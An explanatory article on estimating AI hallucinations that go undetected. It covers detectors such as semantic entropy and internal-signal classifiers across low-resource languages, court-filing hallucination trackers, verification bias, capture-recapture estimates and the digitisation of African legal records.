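A benchmark can estimate the error rate on questions that have a usable record (*e*₁), but not on questions that don't (*e*₂). Suppose 70% of users' questions have a usable record and the model gets 20% of those wrong. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 14%, if it gets all the other questions right, to 44%, if it gets them all wrong. A larger benchmark of the same kind would make the 20% estimate more precise without narrowing that range.

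Benchmarks also cannot measure how many errors users miss. Researchers have the correct answers before the model replies, so the score counts only errors they have detected. A wrong fertility rate for Nigeria and a wrong answer about a little-documented local custom lower the score equally. A reader can check the fertility rate in a public report, but may have to find someone who knows the custom to check the other answer.

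## Detecting errors without a record

A user who asks about an unpublished judgment or a village school may have no record to check the answer against. A hallucination detector looks for signs that the model was guessing. It might repeat the question, examine the model's internal signals or compare answers in two languages. Using the detector doesn't require a record, but developers usually need records to build or adjust it.

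### Asking the same question again

Chatbots choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A model that has learned a fact well should repeat it almost every time, while one that is guessing will often give different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for a wrong answer that depends on this randomness. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

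Anyone can test whether an AI's answers agree by repeating a question in new chats. Agreement was associated with fewer errors in Curran and colleagues' legal test, but in Chen and colleagues' test neither repetition nor stated confidence reliably showed which answer was right.

The program SelfCheckGPT automates the comparison. One version measures how well the wording of a main answer fits a set of further samples. But wording can mislead, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" look different but give the same answer.

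### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping answers by meaning. A second language model compares the sampled answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The program then calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ *P*(*Cᵢ*) ln *P*(*Cᵢ*)

*P*(*Cᵢ*) is the probability of group *i*. If the chatbot's probabilities are unavailable, the program uses the group's share of the samples instead.

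Suppose a user asks a model ten times when a town's hospital opened and gets 1974 six times, 1978 three times and 1981 once. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The program flags an answer as doubtful if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 79%, compared with 69% for entropy calculated from the exact wording.

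Farquhar and colleagues also tested it on biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. They split GPT-4's text into 150 claims, turned each claim into questions and sampled new answers. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

Grouping can also go wrong. In one case, the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and raised a false alarm. Generating ten samples takes much more computation than generating one answer, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a way to estimate the entropy with less.

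### Signals inside the model

As a model writes, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. Researchers can collect answers that they know to be right or wrong and train a small classifier to use these numbers to tell the two apart. The classifier can then check an answer without repeated sampling. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses the same kind of numbers to estimate semantic entropy.

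Users of a commercial chatbot cannot see these numbers, but the company that runs it could build such a detector, and so could anyone running an open model on their own computer.

### Comparing answers in two languages

A Nigerian user could ask for a town's founding date in both Yorùbá and English. If the dates differ, at least one is wrong, but both could still be wrong if they match. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) therefore measures agreement separately for pairs in which both answers are right, one is right or neither is.

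Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two languages. It is right in both languages on 50, right in only one on 20 and wrong in both on 30. If it gives the same wrong answer in both languages on 15 of those 30, its answers match on 65 questions, and 15 of those matching answers (23%) are wrong. A model can give the same wrong answer in both languages when it learns a wrong date from one article and its translations.

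*Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses specialised models, on the theory that a model specialised in Italian, for instance, will give a false detail about Italy a lower probability than other models do. The method needs no reference or extra training. In 14 languages, the passages it marked overlapped only modestly with those people had marked as wrong, scoring around 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The score for Italian was 0.42.

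### Declining to answer

A chatbot can use any of these signals to decide when to say "I don't know". Farquhar and colleagues measure the benefit by removing the questions with the most doubtful answers and calculating accuracy on the rest.

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. Instead, it declines the 30 most doubtful, where it would have got 24 wrong and 6 right. It gets 54 of the remaining 70 right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 77%. The user avoids 24 false answers, loses 6 true ones and still receives 16 false ones without a warning. In a language where most answers are wrong, the model would have to decline most questions to become reliable.

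### Three detectors in five languages

Models make more errors in many low-resource languages. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested whether detectors also get worse in those languages. They used two Mistral and two Llama models, all open and with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The languages were English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

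Three of the five tasks asked for a place's capital, country or official language. The other two were multiple-choice exams in science and the humanities, which were not available in Urdu. Each task had about 2,400 to 2,500 questions per language. When asked for the capital of Irion County in Texas, the largest Llama model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but named other places in Hindi and Bengali.

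The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and a classifier trained on internal signals. The table shows the results for capitals, averaged over the four models. The classifier scores are for a version that uses attention signals, which reflect how the model relates words to one another.

| Capitals | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
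| AUROC, classifier trained in the same language | 80 | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| AUROC, classifier trained in all five languages | 78 | 72 | 68 | 71 | 67 |
| AUROC, classifier trained only in English | 80 | 62 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
| AUROC, SelfCheckGPT | 74 | 70 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 71 | 64 | 59 | 61 | 59 |

The models' accuracy fell by 49 points from English to Bengali, while the score of the classifier trained and tested in the same language fell by only 9. The classifier trained only in English did little better than chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

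The results varied by task:

| Task | Correct answers, English | Correct answers, Bengali | Classifier, English | Classifier trained and tested in Bengali | Classifier trained in English, tested in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 77% | 28% | 80 | 71 | 56 |
| Country | 78% | 28% | 83 | 83 | 62 |
| Official language | 81% | 31% | 84 | 80 | 60 |
| Science exam | 61% | 42% | 77 | 64 | 62 |
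| Humanities exam | 66% | 42% | 76 | 62 | 60 |

Comparing points in this way makes the detectors look more robust than they are, because a useless detector still scores 50. For capitals, the classifier's advantage over chance fell from 30 points in English to 21 in Bengali, a loss of 30%. The models lost 64% of their correct answers, so the detector still declined less. On the science exam, where guessing scores 25%, the models' advantage over chance fell by 53% and the classifier's by almost as much, 48%. For the smallest Mistral model, another version of the classifier fell on that exam from 76 in English to 52 in Bengali, barely better than chance.

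Datta and colleagues suggest that detection holds up better because it is easier. A model writing in Urdu has to choose among many word fragments it rarely saw in training, whereas a detector only has to choose between right and wrong.

They also explain why a detector trained in English can fail in other languages. A signal might be around −5 for wrong English answers and +5 for right ones, but around +10 for wrong Urdu answers and −10 for right ones. A detector trained on either language could separate right from wrong answers in that language almost perfectly, but the English rule would misclassify nearly every Urdu answer.

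Some of the scores are less certain than they look. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, but people who checked 50 Hindi answers about capitals disagreed with this rule on 20% of them. Outside English, most of the rule's errors were correct answers rejected for their spelling, so the models' accuracy in these languages may be somewhat higher than reported. SelfCheckGPT's published scores also varied widely between 10, 15 and 20 samples, while those for semantic entropy were stable, although the researchers describe both sampling detectors as stable. For the smallest Mistral model, SelfCheckGPT averaged 58 on English capitals over the three sample sizes, compared with 71 in the main results.

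### Why this is partly good news

The results suggest that even when a model often answers wrongly in Bengali, its internal signals still contain a useful warning of errors. A developer could pass that warning on to users who have no record to consult. To do this, the developer would need to label answers as right or wrong only once, instead of checking every answer.

But these classifiers need labelled answers to learn from. Datta and colleagues trained each one on about 2,000 labelled answers per task and language. Pooling all five languages worked nearly as well, though the pool still included examples in the language tested.

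In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) translated labelled English answers into French, Bengali and Amharic. Thoresen and Smart released artificial errors in 215 languages and trained detectors for 30 European languages. These methods supply examples in more languages, but translated trivia does not show how a model answers questions about a local court.

Some models may not need labels in the second language. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained classifiers on English answers from six open models and tested them on Arabic answers to the same questions. The table compares these classifiers with ones trained in Arabic.

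| Model | AUROC in Arabic, trained in English | AUROC in Arabic, trained in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 78.0 | 77.6 |
| Aya | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| Ministral | 63.4 | 79.4 |
| Allam | 50.7 | 64.7 |
| Silma | 43.3 | 78.9 |

For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English worked as well as one trained on Arabic. For Silma, the English-trained detector was worse than chance, so it tended to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones, much like the reversed rule in the Urdu example. Alansari and colleagues first put the signals from each language on a common scale, which may have helped. They tested on fewer than 200 questions, and GPT-4o supplied the labels. A developer would still need some labelled Arabic answers to check whether an English-trained detector works for a particular model.

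### Government facts in South African languages

Another way to check a statement without a record is to ask a model whether it is true. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tested this in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted facts from South Africa's government services website, which publishes parallel texts in these languages. It then made false versions by changing one detail, such as replacing Home Affairs with Social Development as the department that issues identity documents.

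The test had 1,750 true and 1,750 false statements in each language. Pairs of annotators reviewed a sample for each South African language and largely agreed (average kappa 0.83). Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters then labelled each statement as factual or a hallucination.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of false statements a model flagged with the share of its flags that were correct.

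| Model | English | isiZulu | isiXhosa | Sepedi | Sesotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 71.3 | 73.2 |
| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| T0++ | 76.2 | 64.4 | 68.2 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 55.4 | 59.2 | 51.2 | 53.4 |

Because half the statements were false, a program that flagged every statement would score 66.7. Seven of the 16 scores in the South African languages are below that.

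The models were also more likely to label statements factual in these languages. They answered "hallucination" in English but "factual" in the local language on 12–17% of statements, depending on the language, and did the reverse on 4–5%. Of the false statements they caught in English, they missed 17% in isiXhosa and 25% in Sepedi. The paper's headline figure, that models detect up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations, is the relative drop in Llama's F1 score, not a count of missed errors.

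Ralethe and Buys also published scores by type of error for two of the models:

| Changed detail | Gemma, English | Gemma, South African languages | Aya, English | Aya, South African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date or period | 85.3 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| Organisation or person | 84.1 | 68.3 | 76.5 | 64.2 |
| Number | 89.3 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 76.4 |
| Place | 83.5 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 67.5 |

Wrong numbers were the easiest errors to detect, while wrong organisations and people were the hardest in the South African languages. Someone who goes to the wrong department because of such an error could lose a day.

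When the researchers gave the models up to five relevant facts from a database, Gemma's score in Sepedi rose from 71 to 85. This method relies on a record, however, and the database had unusually good coverage, with about 88% of the entities mentioned. The errors were also artificial, with one detail changed in each, and chatbots' own mistakes may be harder to isolate. The models judged prepared statements rather than their own answers, so the scores do not measure how often they would catch their own errors.

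### Errors that a model repeats

If a model has learned a falsehood well, asking the same question again won't expose it. Suppose its training text contains an old African statute but not the amendment that changed a deadline. The model may give the old deadline ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy of its answers is then 0, the same as for a well-known truth.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that confidently repeated errors were harder to detect, both by comparing samples and by using a signal from within a single generation. It also found that the same question can produce a repeated error in one model and varying answers in another. Asking a second model could therefore help, unless both learned from the same outdated statute.

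Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not address systematic errors of this kind. According to *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), the most direct way to detect an error a model has learned is to compare the answer with external evidence. The user with the old deadline therefore still needs the amendment to check the answer.

### One threshold in two languages

Detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers a warning. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes how existing sampling methods set this threshold empirically. A developer who tests the threshold only in English could give Bengali users a false sense of security, even if the detector distinguishes hallucinations from correct answers equally well in both languages.

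The models' average accuracy on capitals is 77% in English and 28% in Bengali. We can assume, for illustration, that the detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones in each language.

| Per 1,000 answers | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 230 | 720 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 161 | 504 |
| Wrong answers missed | 69 | 216 |
| Right answers not flagged | 616 | 224 |
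| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 10% | 49% |

The Bengali user receives three times as many unflagged wrong answers as the English user. About half of the unflagged answers in Bengali are wrong, compared with 10% in English. The detector would have to catch about 97% of the wrong Bengali answers to bring that share down to 10% without flagging more right ones. A stricter threshold would catch more errors, but it would also flag more of the few right answers.

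The scores can also shift between languages. Alansari and colleagues found that models gave systematically lower probabilities to the words they chose in Arabic than in English. A threshold based on English probabilities could therefore flag far too many Arabic answers. If a model repeats its errors more consistently in another language, a threshold based on agreement would miss more of them.

To set a suitable threshold, a developer needs labelled answers in each language. Estimating a 70% catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 320 wrong answers, assuming a random sample and a 95% confidence level. At the Bengali error rate above, the developer would have to check about 450 answers to find that many. This is practical for capitals, which appear in any atlas. For rulings that exist only in a court's paper archive, each label could require a trip to the registry. A developer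 who instead applies a threshold set on capitals to rulings cannot know how many false rulings it lets through.

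## Estimating the errors that nobody catches

Nobody can count undetected errors directly, so people often judge the size of the problem by the errors that have been caught. For AI use in court, journalists and judges cite Damien Charlotin's public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, and he notes that court filings contain more fake citations than the list covers.

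### What the lists count

The blog post *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) reports that Charlotin's list had 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025. South Africa was the only African country. On 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them (68%) from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by 23 November. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there.

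New cases seem to be getting rarer. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Late discovery may explain part of it. If these figures go by the date of the decision, about 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 on 29 December 2025, so Charlotin probably found more than 200 of the older decisions after the year ended. The totals for recent quarters may rise in the same way. Newer models may also invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones. Misdescriptions are harder to catch, so the count would then fall faster than the number of errors.

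In July 2025, when the list had 206 cases, MPR News (2025) reported that Charlotin suspected there were "many, many, many more". In November 2026 he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Both statements could be true, because thousands of unlisted cases might still be a small share of all court filings. That share can't be estimated from the list, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

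Other compilers get different totals because they count different things. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 British entries by 28 October, including suspected and disputed ones. A month later, Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) described how the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases from 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to prepare a victim's statement. An analysis in Law360 Canada found 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026 in which courts flagged nonexistent cases. In 29, the court did not establish whether the nonexistent cases had come from AI.

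Lee warns against reading such figures as error rates. People representing themselves account for 64% of his entries and lawyers for 18%, but this doesn't show who makes more errors, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. Comparisons between countries have the same problem.

### From an error to an entry

Several things have to happen before an error appears on such a list, and sparse records can affect all of them.

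| Step | Likely effect of sparse records |
|---|---|
| Someone uses AI for a filing | More likely if a chatbot is the easiest source to reach |
| The AI makes an error | More likely, because the training text mentions local law less often |
| Someone checks the filing and exposes the error | Less likely, because a failed search proves little |
| A judge describes the error in a written decision | Less likely if the judge can't be sure that the case is invented |
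| The court publishes the decision | Less likely in a country that publishes few judgments |
| A compiler finds the decision | Less likely without searchable text, a legal press or local contributors |

Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, illustrates the first and third steps. The lawyers said they had used ChatGPT because their limited research subscription made it hard to find federal precedents. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also generated. Asking for copies, as judges did in *Gilmai v Tol* and the Tanzanian suspension, could fail if a lawyer produces a convincing fake and the court has no original to compare it with.

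Another entry, from Manchester in May 2023, is on the list because the *Law Society Gazette* reported the incident. Charlotin could not tell whether the court had made any formal decision. A similar incident in a country without a legal press would probably leave no public trace.

Compilers can also find errors that a court did not. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the judge gave a warning without establishing whether the plaintiff's brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking software, which found at least two hallucinations. Such software is much less useful in a country whose judgments are mostly on paper.

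Small differences at each step multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers in two countries file the same number of documents containing an invented case.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Filings with an invented case | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that someone exposes it | 60% | 30% |
| Chance that a judge then describes it in writing | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that the court publishes the decision | 90% | 30% |
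| Chance that a compiler finds it | 80% | 30% |
| Expected entries on the list | 216 | 8 |

Country B has as many errors as country A but only one twenty-seventh as many entries. Another country with 8 entries might have few errors, because its lawyers seldom use AI or because they check its output carefully before filing. A low national count therefore does not show whether a country has few errors or many.

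### Errors in rulings

Judges and arbitrators can also rely on invented cases. In two South African examples from 2026, the errors were discovered because someone challenged the decision.

*Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible Ai 'Hallucinations' in Judgment* (Broughton, 2026) reports on an acting judge in Johannesburg whose judgment in a dispute between parents over their children's schooling contained at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations. Some gave the wrong reference for a real case, others misquoted a real case, and one named a case that did not exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagen SA*. The father's lawyers pointed out the errors on appeal, and a senior librarian at the Johannesburg Society of Advocates confirmed them. The three appeal judges still refused the appeal because they thought the acting judge had reached the right result. One of them, Ingrid Opperman, considered AI the most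 plausible explanation for *Lubbe* but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She referred him to the Legal Practice Council, which can discipline lawyers.

The other decision came from a commissioner at the body that handles South African employment disputes. *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination* (Broughton, 2026) reports that the commissioner let six dismissed Post Office workers take their claims to arbitration while the Post Office was in business rescue, a procedure that shields a struggling company from legal proceedings. The commissioner relied on a supposed judgment that these protections did not block such claims, but its citation belonged to a case about immigration and spousal visas. The practitioners managing the rescue asked the Labour Court to intervene. Acting Judge Sean Snyman could not find the judgment either, and he stopped the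 arbitration on 15 October, the day it was due.

If the father had not appealed, the children would still have stayed at the same school, but *Lubbe* would have remained in a public High Court judgment with no warning to lawyers who might cite it. If the rescue practitioners had not gone to court, the arbitration would probably have gone ahead based on an invented precedent. Neither error would have been likely to appear on a public list.

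Both challengers could afford to go to court. The father was wealthy, and the practitioners were acting for a national postal company. The winner has little reason to expose a mistake that helped it, so an error may survive whenever the loser cannot afford an appeal. Even a loser who can afford one needs records good enough to show that the cited case is false.

Judge Opperman had found no reported authority, in South Africa or most other countries, in which a court found that a judge had used AI in a ruling. By May 2026, Charlotin had listed several decisions with apparently invented authorities, although the judges or arbitrators may not have used AI themselves. A Quebec court had annulled an arbitrator's award, Georgia's Supreme Court had vacated a trial court's order, and India's Supreme Court was examining citations in an insolvency tribunal's ruling. *It's "frighteningly likely" many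 US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes an earlier Georgia divorce case in which the judge issued an order drafted by the husband's lawyer. The order relied partly on two fictitious cases, and an appeal court threw it out after the wife appealed. All four decisions had gone before another court, so they provide little evidence about the many rulings that nobody challenges.

### Verification bias

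Doctors measuring the accuracy of a medical test face a similar problem, called verification bias, when they confirm the true diagnosis for only some patients and the test result influences which ones. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on this bias and links it to the "selective labels" problem in machine learning, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

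Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A test detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. Doctors biopsy all 170 people who test positive, but only a tenth of those who test negative, so they will find about 2 of the 20 patients whom the test missed. Among the biopsied patients, the test seems to have detected 80 of 82 cases, or 98%, when it really detected 80%.

The difficulty of checking AI answers can have a similar effect. Suppose every check is correct, and users check 80% of the answers covered by searchable records but only 4% of those covered only by printed ones.

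| | Searchable record | Printed record | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Answers that users check | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| Errors that the checks expose | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| Error rate among checked answers | 10% | 30% | 11% |

Estimating from the checked answers alone gives an error rate of 11%, but the true rate is 20%. The users missed 154 of the 200 errors, and 144 of the missed errors concern printed records.

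A researcher who knows which kind of record each answer needs can correct the estimate by applying each group's error rate to all the answers in that group. In the example, 10% of 500 plus 30% of 500 gives the correct total of 200 errors. But the 30% comes from only 20 checks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. If nobody had checked any answers about printed records, the researcher would have no error rate to apply to that group.

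The correction also assumes that, within each group, users are as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. In practice, people check what looks odd to them. A lawyer may doubt a case because she knows the named judge had already retired, and a researcher who sees only the text of the answer cannot adjust for that knowledge.

Checks can also miss errors. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI programs that write medical notes, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians and an automated reviewer examined the same notes. The clinicians found errors in 6.2% of them and the automated reviewer in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was right and caught every faulty note the clinicians did, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes. But the vendor has an interest in that result, and software can raise false alarms, as İlter's corrected audit of references showed.

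### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many errors two reviewers have both missed. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations from repeated catches. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, analyses a version for two proofreaders that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975.

Suppose two lawyers independently check the same set of AI answers. One finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first lawyer found 12 of the second lawyer's 24 errors, which suggests that the first lawyer finds about half of all errors. If 30 errors are half the total, there are 60. In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors, with *m* in common, then

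total errors ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

Together the lawyers found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different errors, so they missed an estimated 18.

The formula works because, if there are *E* errors, a reviewer who finds each one with probability *p* should find about *p* × *E* of them, and a second reviewer who finds each one with probability *r* should find about *r* × *E*. If they work independently, about *p* × *r* × *E* errors will be on both lists. Multiplying the two reviewers' totals and dividing by the number of errors on both lists leaves *E*.

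With so few errors, the estimate is rough. The Chapman estimate, a variant calculated as (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, gives about 59 errors, with an approximate 95% interval from 42 to 75. The two lawyers could therefore have missed anywhere from almost no errors to more than 30. Klazar proves that Pólya's estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, but the proof's guarantee is very cautious. If reviewers find 50% and 40% of errors, the proof guarantees an estimate within 20% of the true number at least 95% of the time only when there are about 50,000 errors or more.

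The method also depends on several assumptions:

- Finding an error must not make the other reviewer more or less likely to find it.
- Errors must not differ in difficulty in a way that affects both reviewers alike.
- Both reviewers must examine the same answers.
- Everything on their lists must be a real error, and someone must match the two lists correctly.

Reviewers usually find the same easy errors, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Sparse records cause an extreme version of this problem. Suppose the answers contain the 60 errors above and another 40 about judgments that neither lawyer can obtain. The lawyers would still find 30 and 24 errors, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 60, although the true total is 100. More reviewers with the same databases would not help, because none of them could find the other 40.

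Missing records can also make the estimate too high, if a reviewer mistakes genuine but unpublished judgments for inventions. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) works out the effect when one list contains every error and no false flags. If that list has 60 errors and the second reviewer flags 40 items, 30 of them real errors, the formula gives 60 × 40/30 = 80, which is a third too high because only three-quarters of the second reviewer's flags were correct.

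Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. An early study by Eick and colleagues covered 13 review sessions, but the researchers could not yet tell whether their estimates were right because nobody knew the true number of defects. An audit of AI answers would have the same problem unless somebody eventually checked the answers by a better method.

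Researchers could also apply the formula to two lists of court decisions. *Who Checks the Citations* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. After matching these filings to court decisions, researchers could compare the decisions with Charlotin's entries. If the compilers worked independently, the overlap would help estimate how many published decisions both lists had missed, but not how many fabricated citations the courts had failed to notice.

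### An audit of real answers

To measure undetected errors, researchers would have to choose answers at random, before anyone knew which were wrong. An audit could work as follows:

1. In each country, researchers recruit chatbot users who agree to share their conversations, and draw a random sample of answers to legal, medical and local questions.
2. They record which answers each user checked, doubted, corrected or discarded, before telling the user anything about the audit's findings.
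3. Local experts check each answer at whatever cost is necessary, including visits to court registries, clinics and newspaper archives.
4. The experts label each answer as right, wrong or unresolved, and a second expert repeats some of the checks.
5. The researchers look for the errors that users caught in public lists and complaint records.

Suppose the experts check 500 answers in one country and find 390 right and 60 wrong, with 50 unresolved. Users had noticed 20 of the 60 wrong answers, so at least 40 of the 500 answers, or 8%, contained an undetected error. If all 50 unresolved answers were also wrong and unnoticed, the rate would be 18%. Publishing the range of 8% to 18% would be more honest than dropping the unresolved answers, as benchmark builders often do with questions they can't settle.

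The same sample would separate three quantities that public lists mix together. The model's error rate is between 12% and 22%. Users caught 20 of the confirmed errors, or a third. The last step would show how many of those 20 reached any public count.

Researchers would need nearly 700 answers from each of two countries to distinguish an undetected error rate of 10% in one from 15% in the other, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one answer in ten required a trip to an archive, that would mean about 70 trips per country. To save money, researchers could check all the easy answers and a random sample of the expensive ones, then give the sampled ones more weight. Skipping the expensive ones entirely would bring back verification bias.

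Taking part could also change how people behave. Someone who knows that researchers will read a conversation may check more carefully, and asking "did you notice any errors?" encourages people to look again. Legal and medical conversations are private, and the people most willing to share them may not be typical users. Researchers would have to warn a patient who was about to act on dangerous advice, even if the warning affected the results.

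A cheaper experiment could measure only how well people catch errors. To test detection software, Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with inserted citation errors. Researchers could give similar exercises to lawyers in several countries, using local law and only the records the lawyers normally have. Because the researchers would know every inserted error, they could count exactly how many the lawyers missed. But lawyers may check more carefully in an exercise than on a busy day, and the exercise would not show how often chatbots make such errors.

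### Studies that come close

In the largest audit of AI errors in real documents, Zhao and colleagues estimated that four large collections of scientific papers would gain 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. By August, these made up 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law.

They also estimated that about 79% of nonexistent references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. Among 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references, an estimated 85% of the hallucinated references remained in the published journal version. Editors and reviewers let these through even though anyone can look up a paper's title online in seconds.

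Zhao and colleagues consider science arguably the best case for catching such errors, because it has rich indexes, strong citation habits and several layers of review. They infer that hallucinations are probably more common in less structured fields. That is plausible for courts with poor records, but they did not test it. They also looked only for titles that don't exist, so they missed citations of real papers that don't support the claim. Nor could they count errors that authors had removed before submitting.

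In *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, Ash (2026) asks what a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents would find. Auditing filings directly can uncover errors that no judge has noticed. But filings have already passed any checks their authors made, so an audit of filings alone can measure the errors that remain but not how many the authors caught.

In the review of Kenyan consultations by Agweyu and colleagues, unlike in these audits, physicians both judged the AI's advice and recorded what the clinicians did with it. But the physicians worked from one clinic network's electronic notes and did not trace each patient's history elsewhere. A comparison between countries would need expert verdicts paired with users' decisions in places where the notes are on paper or missing.

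## Ways to lower the cost of checking

An audit can estimate how many errors users miss, but it does not make those errors easier to catch. Making them easier to catch requires lowering the cost of a check (*k*) or raising the chance that it exposes an error (*q*). Most ways of doing so also change who bears that cost.

### Putting paper records online

To digitise a record, staff scan the pages, convert the images to text, add details such as the court and date, and publish the result. They then have to keep adding new documents. *African LIIs and Laws.Africa are building the largest free and open access* (Badeva-Bright, 2020) describes a project that added over 21,000 African government gazettes to a free website in three months, with help from library students and software that recognised each gazette's details. Legislation took longer, with almost 5,000 laws from four countries processed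 in just under a year. Each law is linked to a scan of the gazette that published it, so a reader can compare the two within seconds.

The collection was uneven. In January 2020, its Kenyan gazettes went back to 1906, but those from Botswana covered only 1997–1999 and 2018. Some African gazettes were easier to find in the libraries of former colonial powers than in the countries that had issued them.

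A website can add thousands of old documents in bulk and still fall behind if new ones take too long to add. In Ghana in 2019, each new gazette took someone half a day to collect and upload. Laws.Africa's *Principles of law publication* sets a standard of publishing every judgment within 24 hours, whether or not the court considers it important enough for the law reports.

Whether digitisation is worth its cost depends on how many people use the result. Let *F* be the initial cost, *T* the number of years over which to spread it, *U* the yearly upkeep and *n* the number of lookups a year. Then

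cost per lookup = (*F*/*T* + *U*) / *n*

Suppose scanning an archive costs 30,000, spread over ten years, and upkeep costs 7,000 a year. The total is 10,000 a year, or 0.50 per lookup if there are 20,000 lookups a year. If there are only 100, each costs 100, more than the 60 that a trip to the library might cost. Free African legal websites had over three million users in 2020, according to Laws.Africa, so digitising popular statutes should easily be worth the expense. For a rarely used district archive, it may be cheaper to scan a judgment only when someone asks and then leave the copy online for later readers.

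Donors pay for much of this work. Law firms, university libraries and the Johannesburg Bar Library gave Badeva-Bright's project help in kind. Readers without a reliable connection can use the collections offline through a program called Pocket Law, but a downloaded copy won't include any law published since its last update.

### Misread letters and objections to publication

A scan is searchable only if software has read it correctly. If the software misreads 5% of letters at random, it will get a ten-letter surname fully right only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so a search for the exact name will miss 40% of its appearances. A search that tolerates one wrong letter will find about 91%.

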